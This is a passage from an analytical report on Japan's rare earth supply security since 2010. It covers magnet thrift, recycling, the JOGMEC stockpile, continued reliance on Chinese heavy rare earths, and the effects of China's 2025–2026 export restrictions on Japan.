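METI had expected neodymium demand to grow from 5,200 tonnes in 2010 to 7,100 by 2020. *鉱物資源マテリアルフロー*, a JOGMEC presentation (小口, 2023), gives a figure of 4,200 tonnes, though this mainly counts metal for magnets. Part of the growth METI expected probably went to China, whose magnet makers expanded much faster than Japan's. When a Japanese carmaker buys a Chinese magnet instead of a Japanese one, Japan's neodymium consumption falls, but the carmaker's supply is no more secure.

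Using less also does not necessarily reduce China's share of what Japan still buys. China supplied about 50% of Japan's imports of rare earth metals, excluding compounds, in 2018 and 63% in 2024, according to TrendForce (2025). Demand may also soon grow faster than engineers can reduce use. METI's procurement goal for 2030 is 1,200 tonnes of dysprosium and terbium a year (ARC Watching, 2025), nearly three times the estimated dysprosium use in 2024.

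### Recycling factory waste

Recyclers distinguish new scrap, which is manufacturing waste, from old scrap, which comes from discarded products. Japan was already good at recycling new scrap in 2010. Magnet makers cut and grind their blocks to shape, and METI's 2012 report estimates that about 35% of their starting material ends up as sludge and chips. Nearly all of this waste went back to the alloy makers, who returned the cleaner part to the furnace and sent the rest to be separated again. *レアメタルの基礎シリーズ（１１）* (2011), a newsletter from the magnet dealer NeoMag, puts the waste at 20 to 30% and adds that companies had recently begun exporting a good deal of it because recycling it in Japan was unprofitable.

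At METI's rate, a factory needs about 154 tonnes of material to make 100 tonnes of magnets. If it recycles all the waste, it has to buy only 100 tonnes, about a third less. But Japan already had most of this saving when the shipments stopped. Recycling this waste also cannot replace imports, because a factory with no fresh material to cut soon has no waste to recycle.

### Recycling old products

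Old scrap could in principle replace imports, because the rare earths in discarded products such as air conditioners are already in Japan, but the country recovered practically none of them in 2010. METI subsidised 62 recycling projects the next year, and manufacturers began with the products easiest to collect.

Hitachi announced a machine in December 2010 that shook hard drives apart and freed about 100 magnets an hour, compared with about 12 for a worker with hand tools. It was also developing a way to remove magnets from air-conditioner compressors. By September 2012 companies were running trials on both hard drives and compressors. They had worked out the basic techniques for hybrid-car drive motors, washing machines and power steering but had not yet started trials. Extracting neodymium and dysprosium from a loose magnet was already a commercial process, but getting the magnet out of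 the product was difficult.

Honda and Japan Metals & Chemicals recycled a different product, the nickel-metal hydride batteries in hybrid cars. From 2012 they recovered more than 80% of the rare earths in used batteries at high purity, and in 2013 Honda put some of the recovered material into new batteries. Few hybrids were old enough to scrap, so Honda used batteries from cars that the 2011 earthquake and tsunami had ruined before it could sell them. These batteries contain mischmetal, a mixture of mostly lanthanum and cerium. Japan uses a lot of it, about 3,550 tonnes a year according to JOGMEC, but recovering it does little for the supply of dysprosium.

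The government calculated how much recycling could supply if Japan collected every old computer, large appliance and hybrid car and extracted all the neodymium and dysprosium:

| Year | Share of neodymium demand | Share of dysprosium demand |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 0.9% | 0.6% |
| 2015 | 1.6% | 2.3% |
| 2020 | 2.7% | 4.7% |
| 2025 | 6.6% | 10.9% |

The 2025 shares amount to roughly 460 tonnes of neodymium and 80 tonnes of dysprosium, based on the demand METI then forecast for 2020. The 80 tonnes is more than all the dysprosium and terbium Lynas produced in the year to June 2026, but it is an upper limit, and Japan has come nowhere near it. METI wrote in March 2026 that recycling magnets from discarded products was still making little progress.

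Each product contains little rare earth. An air conditioner has about 100 grams of magnet, so a recycler has to open 10,000 of them to collect one tonne of magnet, of which about 300 kilograms is rare earth. The recycler seldom knows which magnet recipe the manufacturer used, and has to pay to separate the mixture into single elements. Japan also exports some old products before anyone can dismantle them.

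Cars and appliances last for many years, so most of the magnets sold since 2010 are still in use. METI estimates that about 300 tonnes of magnets became recoverable from cars and wind turbines in 2020, and that this will rise to 1,000 tonnes in 2030, 2,500 in 2040 and 5,000 in 2050. Japan uses more than 10,000 tonnes of neodymium magnets a year, so even full recovery in 2030 would meet less than a tenth of today's demand, though the estimate excludes appliances and the small motors in cars.

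Prices also fell after July 2011, before most of the subsidised projects could have earned much, and recyclers had no JOGMEC loan like the one that kept Lynas going. According to 坂本, 木村 and 寒川 (2026), in *レアメタルやレアアースなどの重要元素のリサイクル*, written for the state research agency NEDO, unstable prices and high recovery costs still make it hard to recycle elements that are thinly dispersed in products. NEDO's *部素材からのレアアース分離精製技術開発事業*, which runs until the 2027 fiscal year, aims to recover and separate dysprosium and terbium from ore and scrap magnets at a competitive cost. An earlier NEDO project on magnets from used motors ran from 2012 to 2014.

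METI wants to double Japan's 2020 recycling capacity by 2030. To recycle scrap abroad as well, it agreed in 2025 to put about €100 million, through JOGMEC, into Caremag, a French plant that is to process 2,000 tonnes of old magnets a year along with ore concentrate. Those 2,000 tonnes are twice the quantity METI expects Japanese cars and wind turbines to yield in 2030.

### The stockpile

Japan set up its rare metal reserve in 1983, after the oil crises of the 1970s. JOGMEC borrows money to buy the metal and keeps it in its own warehouses, and the state pays the interest and running costs. METI asked for ¥530 million (under $4 million) to cover these costs in the 2024 fiscal year, according to its *鉱物資源安定供給確保事業費補助金（希少金属備蓄対策事業）*. That excludes the price of the metal, but JOGMEC can eventually sell the metal, so a reserve is cheap to maintain compared with a refinery.

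For most of the stockpile's history, the target was 60 days of normal consumption, 42 in state warehouses and 18 in private ones, or half as much for metals with safer supply. The private share was voluntary, whereas oil companies must by law hold 70 days' worth, according to METI's *レアメタル備蓄制度の見直しについて*. The rules covered 34 metals, counting the rare earths as one and including gallium and germanium, but JOGMEC did not have to buy them all. In 2020 Argus reported that the reserve contained seven: nickel, chrome, tungsten, cobalt, molybdenum, manganese and vanadium. If that list was complete, Japan's state reserve still held no rare earths ten years after the stoppage.

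The government rewrote the rules that year. METI's draft policy, *石油天然ガス・金属鉱物資源機構 金属鉱産物の備蓄に係る基本方針（案）* (2020), describes the reserve as a "last resort" and bases the target on state stocks alone. JOGMEC scores each metal on Japan's dependence on particular countries, the likelihood of a disruption (including past embargoes), domestic supply and the trend in demand. METI then sets the number of days. The usual target is still 60 days, but it could be as high as 180 for metals with high geopolitical risk, according to the IEA's *International Resource Strategy*. METI keeps the actual targets and quantities secret to avoid moving the market and for economic security.

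A company that runs short can ask JOGMEC for metal. Before 2020, JOGMEC needed government consent for every release, which took time. Now the government approves a multi-year plan that lets JOGMEC release metal to Japanese companies without further consent when supply is tight. The minister can also order an emergency release. JOGMEC may sell or exchange older stock to maintain quality or to switch to forms that factories now use. After a release, it must refill the reserve without disturbing the market, so it may have to wait until the shortage ends to buy more.

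A simple formula gives the time a reserve would last:

days of cover = days of normal use in stock ÷ (1 − share from other suppliers − share of demand dropped)

If Japan held 180 days' worth of dysprosium and had no other source, the stock would last about six months. It would last nine months if Lynas met 35% of demand, as Sojitz's optimistic estimate implies, and about thirteen if factories also cut their use by a fifth. Thrift makes a stockpile last longer too, because a stock that makes 60 days' worth of motors with the old magnets makes 100 days' worth if each motor needs 40% less dysprosium.

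But a new mine or refinery takes much longer than that. Jiji Press' *Japan Struggling to Reduce Rare Earth Dependence on China* (2026) cites experts who say an investment may need more than ten years before it supplies anything. A reserve can keep factories open while diplomats negotiate or an almost finished plant starts up, but not for as long as it takes to build a replacement.

The reserve also has to hold material in the form its users need. After China imposed licensing on seven medium and heavy rare earths and their magnets in April 2025, Japan's large magnet makers kept working from ample inventories, according to Mizuho Bank's *レアアースのサプライチェーン強靭化を支える企業戦略*. But some big carmakers had to slow production for a time because they could not get finished magnets. A car factory cannot use dysprosium oxide until it has been made into a magnet of the right shape.

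JOGMEC was adding to its rare earth stocks in January 2026, but a government official declined to tell Jiji how much it held. In the 2026 restrictions, too, the damage to each industry has depended partly on what companies had stored beforehand, according to an analyst in Creamer Media's *Corporate Japan's rare earth warnings get louder* (2026).

| Measure | Size | Lead time | Durability |
|---|---|---|---|
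| Dysprosium diffusion | 30–40% less dysprosium in the motors described above | About two years, after earlier research | Lasts as long as the design, but growing demand can cancel the saving |
| Dysprosium-free magnets | All the dysprosium in a motor, where the motor allows it | Six years from the stoppage to the first hybrid car | Lasts as long as the design |
| Recycling factory waste | Up to 35% of the material fed into magnet making | Already running in 2010 | Ends soon after fresh supply ends |
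| Recycling old products | None in 2010; at most 7% of neodymium and 11% of dysprosium demand by 2025 | Decades, as cars and appliances wear out | Grows as more magnets reach the scrapyard |
| State stockpile | Usually 60 days of use, perhaps 180 for the riskiest metals; real amounts secret | As fast as JOGMEC can buy without raising prices | Until the stock runs out |

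## Why did Japan stay dependent on China for heavy rare earths?

A stockpile gives factories time to find another supplier, but Japan had almost no other supplier of dysprosium, terbium and yttrium. China's share of Japan's total rare earth imports fell by about a third in the decade after 2010, then rose again. Its share of Japan's heavy rare earth imports was still 100% in 2022.

### What the import figures count

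Tagami, in Solís and Tagami, gives the most often quoted decline in China's share, from 85% in 2009 to 58% in 2020. Jiji Press reports a fall from 90% to 60%, which is probably the same decline in round numbers. METI also puts China at about 60% in the 2021 trade statistics, with Vietnam second at about 16%.

Later figures are higher. JOGMEC, cited by the *Wall Street Journal*, has put China's share at about 70%. Daiwa Institute of Research (2025) quotes 71.9% for 2024, but this is a share of Japan's spending on eight rare earth items, not of tonnage. By weight, Metalnomist's *Japan's Growing Reliance on China for Rare Earths* (2024) gives 79.6% for the first half of 2024, and *Japan leans more on China for rare earths despite lower imports* (Maekawa and Inajima, 2026) gives Bloomberg's count of about 76% for January 2026. Both weight figures are based on the metal contained in shipments,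 so a tonne of oxide counts for less than a tonne of pure metal. Since the figures do not form a single series, some of the gap between 58% and 76% may come from differences in method.

The share did rise, though, even between years that the same source measured in the same way. Metalnomist's figure was 6.5 percentage points higher than a year earlier, and Bloomberg's was 3.4 points higher.

Metalnomist reports that Japan imported 9,898 tonnes of rare earths in the first half of 2024, 21% more than a year before. The import shares imply that purchases from China grew by about 1,900 tonnes, while purchases from all other countries fell from about 2,200 tonnes to 2,000. Metalnomist says low prices and delays to projects outside China held back new sources. Some of the extra Chinese material was cerium, for which China overtook France as the main supplier of compounds. Cerium is cheap, and some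 glass polishers have already replaced it, so buying more of it from China raises China's overall share without giving Beijing much new leverage.

China's share of Japan's rare earth imports can rise even when Japan buys less from China. In January 2026, Chinese shipments to Japan fell 5.7% from a year earlier, to 1,127 tonnes, but Japan's total imports fell by nearly 10%.

Lynas hardly appears in these statistics. Japan recorded only about one tonne from Malaysia that month, against 221 from Vietnam and 79 from France. Monthly figures fluctuate a lot, but Lynas material may also reach Japan through other countries. If a plant in Vietnam turns Lynas oxide into metal, customs officers would probably record the metal as Vietnamese. The usual customs categories also leave out finished magnets, so magnets that Japanese companies buy from China don't count toward China's share.

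### The shares for each element

| Material | China's share of Japan's imports | Period |
|---|---|---|
| All rare earths, by metal content | 79.6% | First half of 2024 |
| Rare earth metals without compounds, the nearest figure for neodymium | 63% | 2024 |
| Cerium compounds | 50.6% | First half of 2024 |
| Cerium oxide | 83.5% | First half of 2024 |
| Yttrium oxide | 98.7% | First half of 2024 |
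| Heavy rare earths, including dysprosium and terbium | 100% | 2022 |

The heavy rare earth figure comes from a METI presentation, which does not break the group down by element. The metals figure comes from TrendForce's *Japan Reportedly Develops Tech to Cut Heavy Rare Earth Use* and is only a rough guide to neodymium, because the category includes other metals.

Most ores contain plenty of neodymium, and 渡邊 argues that Japan's rare earth problem is really a dysprosium problem. 渡邊 estimates that Japan uses 400 to 450 tonnes of dysprosium a year, which is only about 2% of its rare earth use. Japan could therefore cut its overall dependence on China to 58% and still buy all its dysprosium there.

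A low Chinese share of imports doesn't prove that supply is secure either. China sent Japan no dysprosium or terbium products between January and June 2026, according to Caixin Global's *Japan Faces Heavy Rare Earth Shortage as China Curbs Supply* (2026), so its share of those imports fell to zero as Japanese manufacturers ran short.

### Why heavy rare earths are hard to produce elsewhere

Clays in southern China and Myanmar hold rare earths loosely, so miners can wash them out with a salt solution. In the hard-rock ores of Australia and the United States, the rare earths are inside minerals that workers must crush and break down with heat and strong chemicals. Those minerals often contain radioactive thorium.

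The hard-rock ores also contain too little dysprosium relative to other rare earths. Outside the clays, it makes up less than 1% of the rare earths in an ore. In average monazite it is 0.6%, so a miner would have to process 67,000 to 75,000 tonnes of mixed oxides to get the dysprosium Japan uses in a year. That is almost four times Japan's consumption of all rare earths, and the miner would have to sell or store the rest, much of it cerium. Similarly, dysprosium and terbium made up less than 0.5% of Lynas's output in the year to June 2026.

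Some deposits outside China contain more of the heavy elements, but their owners have usually sent the ore to China. METI attributes this to the cost of electricity and of handling radioactive material outside China, and says that China does nearly 100% of the world's heavy rare earth refining. Yokoyama (2021), a researcher at the Nakasone Peace Institute in Tokyo, strongly suspects that Chinese producers became dominant by spending too little on environmental protection. Plants that protect their workers and neighbours cost more, and Tagami considers refining costs a bigger obstacle than ore supply.

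A refinery also has to recover these costs from very few tonnes. Carester, the French company building the Caremag plant, planned to produce 600 tonnes of dysprosium and terbium oxides a year and described this as 15% of world output, which implies a total of around 4,000 tonnes. A single new plant can therefore add enough supply to lower the prices it depends on. Tagami warns that existing suppliers could lower prices further by raising their own output, and that private companies may not invest unless someone guarantees to buy everything they make.

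Prices are unstable even when nobody is trying to drive out a rival. SMM, a Chinese price-reporting firm, reported in its *Review of the First Half of 2024 for Rare Earth Industry* (2024) that the price of dysprosium oxide fell 27% and that of terbium oxide 28% over those six months. A refinery expecting a 25% profit margin would have lost all of it in that time.

Export controls make the risk greater, because they split the market in two. In October 2026, yttrium cost $9 a kilogram in China and $1,150 to $1,175 outside it, according to Наумова (2026), in *FT*, a summary in the Russian newspaper *Kommersant* of a *Financial Times* report. Almost any yttrium plant would look profitable at the higher price. But Beijing could issue more export licences at any time and bring that price much closer to China's, so investors have reason to doubt that it will last.

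### How Beijing responded

Yang, a political scientist at National Chengchi University in Taiwan, argues that Beijing deliberately acted to counter Japan's attempt to reduce its dependence on China. Yang also argues that Beijing tightened its control of the rare earth industry because it had failed to control prices after 2010.

In December 2023 the Chinese government tightened its limits on exporting rare earth technology, including magnet-making know-how, as Mizuho Bank (2025) reports. METI lists technical skill among the reasons that heavy rare earth refining stays in China, so these limits probably slow newcomers more than limits on ore would. For example, a new refinery outside China cannot simply hire a Chinese engineering firm to design its separation line.

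China's first comprehensive rare earth regulations took effect in October 2024. They declare the resources state property, put mining and separation under production quotas, and require companies to record their products in a tracing system. The government can use the quotas to raise or lower supply, which sets the price for everyone. The tracing system makes it easier to find out which exporter sold to whom.

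After the 2010 stoppage, Japanese trading houses got material through intermediaries in other countries. China's export control law, in force since 2020, closes that route, at least on paper, by requiring Beijing's permission when a company outside China re-exports a product containing controlled Chinese items. Since April 2025 those items have included dysprosium, terbium and yttrium.

It is harder to show that Beijing used low prices to harm Japan's projects. Chinese producers lost money on the same price falls, and since 2020 China has taxed medium and heavy rare earths at 20%, compared with 7% to 12% for light ones, which raises the cost of the elements Japan finds hardest to replace. The controls of 2023 to 2025 also affected American and European buyers, so Japan was at most one of several targets. But a new refinery would have had trouble competing with Chinese prices whether or not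 Beijing intended to harm it.

### Who pays in a calm year

Japanese companies could still have paid more for dysprosium from outside China. Tagami points out that the government can urge companies to diversify and even subsidise them, but managers answer to customers who want lower prices and shareholders who want dividends.

The magnet makers that buy dysprosium also have far less to lose from a shortage than the carmakers they supply. A carmaker could easily absorb the higher price of non-Chinese dysprosium, but a magnet maker that pays it loses orders to competitors that don't, unless the carmaker agrees to pay extra. A carmaker that agrees to pay also helps keep open a refinery that its competitors can use in the next crisis, so each company is better off if another one pays.

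In June 2026, METI acknowledged that some of the projects it had supported after 2010 became unprofitable once Chinese supplies resumed. It also thought that some manufacturers might have moved production abroad because they could not get enough rare earths in Japan. If so, the shortage removed some of the Japanese customers that a new refinery would have needed.

According to METI, the best deposits are also getting harder to secure, and a growing number of projects fall outside what JOGMEC can support on its usual terms.

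### The projects meant to close the gap

| Project | Stage in late 2026 | Tonnage | Next date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caremag, France | Under construction | 600 tonnes of dysprosium and terbium oxides a year planned | Planned start at the end of 2026 |
| Lofdal, Namibia | Development studies | No figure in the July 2026 announcement | Investment decision by March 2027 |
| Goiás, Brazil | Memorandum with the state government | None promised to Japan | None set |
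| Minamitorishima, Japan | Samples raised from the seabed | 50 tonnes of mud so far | Mining test in February 2027 |
| Dong Pao, Vietnam | Stalled | Little output | None set |
| Exports from India | Delhi asked its state miner to suspend them in 2025 | About 1,000 tonnes in 2024, mostly light rare earths | None set |

Caremag, the recycling and refining plant that JOGMEC is helping to finance, is the only project in the table likely to supply Japan with heavy rare earths in quantity before 2030. The partners said in March 2025 that Japan would receive half of the plant's dysprosium and terbium, or about 300 tonnes a year at full output. Lynas would add 47 tonnes if it continues at its 2026 rate and Japan takes its full 75%. The total of about 350 tonnes would be roughly four-fifths of Japan's estimated dysprosium use today.

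It would be less than a third of METI's goal of 1,200 tonnes of dysprosium and terbium for 2030. But that goal may be too high. METI took the IEA's forecast that world demand in 2030 will be 3.2 times the 2020 level and applied it to Japan, which implies that Japan used only about 375 tonnes in 2020. METI's previous forecast for neodymium also assumed strong growth, much of which seems to have gone to Chinese magnet makers instead. If Japan's magnet industry grows more slowly than the world's, Caremag and Lynas could cover a large part of its needs.

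In August 2026 the price agency Argus judged that the JOGMEC-backed projects were still one to two years from large-scale production, and expected the shortage to last until at least 2027. A separation plant usually takes time to reach its planned purity and volume, as Lynas found at Kuantan. Caremag also needs a steady supply of old magnets and ore concentrate, which other buyers will also want.

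Lofdal is a proposed mine, and much further from production. JOGMEC has paid for exploration there since 2020. In July 2026 it made the first payment of an investment worth up to C$47.7 million ($33.9 million) in the Toyota Tsusho unit developing the deposit, according to Mining Weekly's *Japan's Jogmec to invest up to $34m in Toyota Tsusho* (2026). Toyota Tsusho is the Toyota group's trading arm, so the project at least has a partner tied to a carmaker. The partners aim to make the final investment decision, which would commit the money to build, by March 2027, according to Caixin (2026). If they keep to that date, the decision will come about seven years after JOGMEC first paid for exploration. They will still have to build the mine, and they will need a refinery outside China that can take the ore.

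Brazil has about 21 million tonnes of rare earth reserves, second only to China, and a large mine opened in the state of Goiás in 2024. JOGMEC signed a memorandum of understanding with the state in 2026, according to the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank. The memorandum does not entitle Japan to any rare earths, and Japan faces a richer competitor there, the United States. In February 2026 the US government announced an investment of more than $500 million in Goiás, about fifteen times what JOGMEC has set aside for Namibia. The US investment may still help Japan if it increases the amount of heavy rare earths on sale outside China, but American buyers would have a strong claim on the output.

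The mud around Minamitorishima, a Japanese island almost 2,000 kilometres from Tokyo, is the only large source that Japan would own outright. Estimates put the deposit at about 16 million tonnes of rare earths, according to Miura (2026), a researcher at the Japan Research Institute. Geologists do not count it as a reserve because that term covers only what miners can extract commercially. In early 2026 a drilling ship raised about 50 tonnes of material from nearly 6,000 metres down. It contained yttrium, gadolinium and dysprosium, according to The Straits Times' *Japan to test rare earth mining 6km underwater in February 2027* (2026).

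*Japan's deep-sea rare earth breakthrough reshaping supply chains* (Sim, 2026) reports that the mud is rich in medium and heavy rare earths and less radioactive than Chinese deposits. That could make refining cheaper and less controversial. But the test in February 2027 will mainly show whether the ship can lift mud in bulk, not whether anyone can do so at a price manufacturers would pay. Japan also still has to build a refinery for the mud. Without one, it would have to send the mud abroad for separation, and nearly all the plants that can separate heavy rare earths are in China.

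Japan has been disappointed by such agreements before. In October 2010, weeks after the trawler collision, Japan and Vietnam agreed to develop the Dong Pao deposit in northern Vietnam. Vietnam does not appear in Miura's list of the main mining countries in 2024, which goes down to Russia's 2,500 tonnes, so the deal had yielded little after fourteen years. Prices collapsed soon after the agreement, and the project had no lender to support it through low prices as JOGMEC supported Lynas. Vietnam is therefore probably Japan's second-largest supplier because of its processing plants rather than its mines.

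Japan's project in India got further. Under a 2012 agreement, the Indian state miner IREL supplied material to a local Toyota Tsusho subsidiary, which processed it for export to Japan. According to Reuters, the subsidiary shipped more than 1,000 tonnes to Japan in 2024. In June 2025 Reuters reported that the Indian government had asked IREL to suspend the agreement and keep the material for Indian manufacturers. India has 7.5% of the world's reserves but mined only 0.7% of world output in 2024, so it had little to share. Japan lost priority, even with a friendly supplier, once that supplier wanted the material for itself. The loss did not worsen the shortage of dysprosium much, because Indian ore, like Mount Weld's, contains mostly light rare earths.

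## What happened when China restricted supplies to Japan again?

Sojitz had been importing Lynas's dysprosium for about a month when Japan and China fell out again, over Taiwan, which China claims. In November 2025 Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, told parliament that a Taiwan emergency could become a "survival-threatening situation" for Japan, the legal test for sending Japanese forces to help an ally under attack. According to *日媒：中国稀土磁体对日出口环比下降近35%* (2026), a Chinese-language report by the Russian agency Sputnik relaying Japan's Kyodo news agency, Beijing reinstated its restrictions on Japanese seafood and advised its citizens not to visit Japan. It also restricted exports of rare earths and other critical minerals.

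The 2010 stoppage lasted about two months. By November 2026, the new one had lasted about a year and had no end date, so it was a much harder test of what Japan had built since 2010.

### What China forbids

China could cut Japan off without a new rule because its April 2025 licensing rules apply to every destination, and officials can delay or refuse a licence without announcing it. The rules cover samarium, gadolinium, terbium, dysprosium, lutetium, scandium and yttrium. Наумова reports that China effectively blocked yttrium exports to Japan in November 2025. According to InfoQuest's *ญี่ปุ่นเผชิญวิกฤตแร่หายาก* (2026), a Thai news agency report on Chinese customs data, dysprosium and terbium shipments ended the same month.

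MOFCOM, China's Ministry of Commerce, announced a measure aimed specifically at Japan on 6 January 2026. It covers all dual-use items, meaning goods with both civilian and military uses. By the autumn, several sets of rules overlapped:

| Date | Rule | What it requires or forbids |
|---|---|---|
| 4 April 2025 | Announcement 18 | Exporters need a licence for the seven rare earths, whatever the destination |
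| 9 October 2025 | Announcements 55 to 58, 61 and 62 | Controls on five more rare earths, production equipment, technology and some foreign-made goods with Chinese content. China suspended them in November 2025 and has extended part of the suspension to 10 January 2027 |
| 6 January 2026 | Announcement 1 | No dual-use exports to Japan's military, for military use, or to anyone whose use could strengthen Japan's military |
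| 24 February 2026 | Announcements 11 and 12 | No dual-use exports to 20 named Japanese entities, and stricter licence reviews for 20 more on a watch list |
| Late June 2026 | Additions to the February list | No dual-use exports to another 20 entities, which brings the total to 40 |

Asiatopro's *中国のレアアース輸出規制はいま何が有効か* (2026), a guide on a Japanese rare earth website, details the 2025 rules. EconoTimes' *China Defends Japan Export Curbs Amid Yttrium Shortage Warning* (2026) and Hamamoto's *Three years of rare metal controls* (2026) cover the January and February rules. The June additions included Japan's National Institute for Defense Studies and Mitsubishi Electric subsidiaries, according to Japan Today's *China has stalled Japan-bound exports of various critical minerals*.

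The last part of the January ban is the vaguest and probably matters most to ordinary companies. Almost any advanced manufacturer makes something that could strengthen a military, so a Chinese exporter can't be sure which customers are safe. Some suppliers hesitate to ship even with a licence because they fear the goods will reach a banned user, 王 (2026) reports in *比中国贵125倍！欧洲日本百万美元难买氧化钇*, on the Chinese news site Guancha. In May, Chinese authorities detained two Japanese employees of the Fuji Electric group over an alleged attempt to take rare earth products abroad. In July, MOFCOM opened a channel for reporting violations that involve strategic minerals. Some of the drop in trade may therefore be due to exporters' fear rather than refused licences.

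### What stopped and what kept moving

| Material | Quantity reaching Japan in 2026 | Change from a year earlier |
|---|---|---|
| Dysprosium, all countries | 13 tonnes, January to June | −82% |
| Yttrium, all countries | 204 tonnes, January to June | −74% |
| Yttrium oxide, all countries | 294 tonnes, January to September | About −70% |
| Yttrium oxide, China only | 18 tonnes, January to September | −98% |
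| Magnets, China only | 111 tonnes in July | −52% |
| Magnets, China only | 212 tonnes in August | −17% |
| Rare earth metals, China only | August | −11% |
| Rare earth compounds, China only | August | −48% |

The half-year import figures are Japanese finance ministry data reported in *Japan's H1 dysprosium raw mineral imports plunge 82%* (2026) by Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper. The August figures are Chinese customs data reported in China Economic Review's *Japan's rare earth imports see continued decline as China's trade limits continue* (2026).

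Chinese and Japanese customs statistics on dysprosium differ. China recorded no shipments to Japan in the first half of 2026. Japan recorded none from China in January, February, May or June, which implies that some arrived in March or April. Both could be right, because customs offices usually record imports by country of origin and exports by the country the seller ships them to. If a trader in South Korea bought Chinese dysprosium in 2025 and resold it to Japan in March, Japan would count it as Chinese, while China would have counted it months earlier as an export to South Korea. The two countries may also classify alloys differently. The difference matters little, because Japan's dysprosium imports from all countries came to only 13 tonnes.

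Lynas may have supplied much of that. It produced 27 tonnes of dysprosium and terbium oxides in the same six months, and Japan had a claim on at least half.

The 82% fall probably understates the loss, because China's licensing began in April 2025 and had already disrupted the half-year used for comparison. The fall implies that Japan imported about 72 tonnes in the first half of 2025, but by the estimate in an earlier section, Japanese factories use 200 tonnes or more in half a year. Some of the difference presumably arrives in alloys or comes from stocks and factory waste.

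Magnet shipments fell later than raw material shipments. From July 2025 to February 2026 China sent Japan more than 200 tonnes of magnets a month, according to 俄罗斯卫星通讯社's *中国7月对日稀土磁体出口减半* (2026). The monthly figure dropped to just over 180 tonnes in March and April, 123 in May, 128 in June and 111 in July, then nearly doubled in August. Hamamoto notes that the press gave no reason for the rebound. The rebound may not mean much for carmakers, because the monthly totals combine magnets that contain dysprosium, which need a licence, with magnets that don't.

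China still had magnets to sell. Its worldwide magnet exports fell only 3.6% in July, while Japan's share dropped from about 4% to 2%, according to News On Japan's *China's Rare-Earth Magnet Exports to Japan Halve in July*. In June, magnet exports to South Korea nearly tripled from a year earlier, though licensing had depressed the 2025 figure, according to 俄罗斯卫星通讯社's *日媒：中国对日稀土磁体出口持续低迷，6月仅128吨* (2026). Hsiao's *China's magnet exports hit record highs* (2026) reports record worldwide sales for the first half of the year. Total Chinese exports of rare earths, excluding magnets, fell 8.7% by weight from January to October, according to ПРАЙМ's *Китай сократил экспорт редкоземельных металлов на 8,7%* (2026).

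Restrictions on other materials vary widely. China has sent Japan no molybdenum powder, which is used in missile parts, since January. It sent no tungsten carbide or tungsten powder from February to at least July. Antimonial lead, used in bullets and car parts, arrived only in February. Shipments of some gallium products stopped from January to April and resumed in May. *China resumes gallium exports to Japan after 4-month suspension* (Nurmamat, 2026) links the resumption to civilian demand. Germanium exports had barely changed by early summer. Graphite exports had not changed by then either, but shipments of natural flake graphite fell by more than a third in August.

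### Beijing's explanation

China describes the restrictions as arms control. Mao Ning, a foreign ministry spokesperson, said on 21 October 2026 that the controls were lawful and aimed to prevent Japan's "remilitarization" and attempts to acquire nuclear weapons, according to Global Times' *Export controls on Japan aim to prevent 'remilitarization,' nuclear ambitions* (2026). MOFCOM says it reviews civilian applications as normal.

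The list of halted metals gives the official account some support, since tungsten, molybdenum and antimony have obvious uses in weapons, and gallium shipments did resume. Yttrium is much harder to explain this way. Jet engines need it, but so do civilian turbines and chip factories, and a policy aimed at military users would not cut yttrium sales to Japan by 98%. The timing also counts against the official account, because heavy rare earth shipments stopped in the same month as Takaichi's remark, about two months before MOFCOM published any rule on Japanese military users. Political pressure better explains both the yttrium cut and the timing, whatever legal form the restrictions took.

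### The yttrium warning

On 20 October 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that Japan had only a few months of yttrium left. Japanese officials and trading executives told the newspaper that shortages could disrupt car, defence and chip production. *Japan är nära att få slut på viktig metall* (Stenlund, 2026), a Swedish summary, adds that the shortage could become acute before the year ends. Two days later Japan's chief cabinet secretary, Minoru Kihara, denied that yttrium was about to run out, according to a Kyodo report relayed in *中国1至9月稀土钇对日出口骤减98%* (俄罗斯卫星通讯社, 2026). The economy minister, Ryosei Akazawa, also denied it.

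Nobody outside the government can settle this, because the size of the reserve is secret. The officials who spoke to the newspaper were seeking American help, so they had a reason to make things sound urgent. Ministers had a reason to play down any problem, since admitting one could set off the kind of panic buying that worsened the 2010 price spike.

The import figures make the October warning of trouble within months plausible. Japan received about 30% of its usual yttrium from January to September. If its public and private stocks together covered 180 days of normal use when shipments fell sharply in December 2025, they would have lasted until about August 2026 with 30% still arriving. If users had also cut demand by a fifth, the stocks would have lasted until about December. The 180 days are an assumption, and the 2025 imports may include some stockbuilding.

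The price gap between China and elsewhere has not closed since the warning. In November yttrium oxide still cost about 125 times as much in Europe as in China, according to Argus figures that 王 reports. In September Japanese importers paid 64 times as much per tonne for yttrium as a year earlier. Dysprosium cost about 20 times as much outside China as inside it, and terbium about 8 times as much.

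Paying more has not solved the problem, though. Japan imported 204 tonnes in the first half of the year, and the nine-month figure implies about 90 more from July to September, slightly below the first half's quarterly average. Ramón Barúa, chief executive of the rare earth mine developer Aclara, thinks the yttrium on sale outside China may be what traders stored before the controls. If so, higher prices mostly determine who gets the remaining stock.

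Japan has also tried diplomacy through Washington. American and Japanese officials and companies met on 10 September to discuss yttrium, and Japan hoped that large American companies would press their government to raise the matter with Beijing. The Trump administration asked China to increase exports to Japan as well as to the United States. On a call with China in early November, the American side raised rare earths again, and according to 王 the Chinese side responded by talking about American restrictions on China.

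### Which companies ran short

The restrictions most clearly hurt Mitsui Kinzoku, a Japanese metals company. At a plant in Fukuoka, it turns yttrium from China into coating material for chipmaking equipment, and it sells some of that material back to Chinese customers. In April 2026 it opened a sales office in Shenyang to expand these sales. By August its president said that yttrium was too scarce to spare any for export to China, and that the new office might have to close.

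Companies further down the supply chain have fared better. The memory chipmaker Kioxia and the engine-parts maker IHI both said in the autumn that their production was unaffected. A large Japanese maker of electronic components told Kyodo that it was still using its stocks but finding new material harder to buy. A chipmaker usually buys coated parts, not yttrium, so it can draw on its suppliers' inventories as well as its own. Suppliers also protect their largest customers. When two North American coating companies had to pause some production in February, one saved its remaining yttrium for engine makers and turned away small and foreign buyers. A Japanese customer without much buying power could be among the last to be supplied in such a shortage.

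Carmakers have a different kind of protection that depends on Beijing. People in the rare earth industry told Japanese reporters that licences for magnets with dysprosium are extremely hard to get, and that China tends to grant one only when a car factory or similar plant is close to stopping. This would explain why production lines have mostly kept running while magnet imports halved. It would also make a running factory weak evidence of Japan's resilience, because China may have chosen not to stop it.

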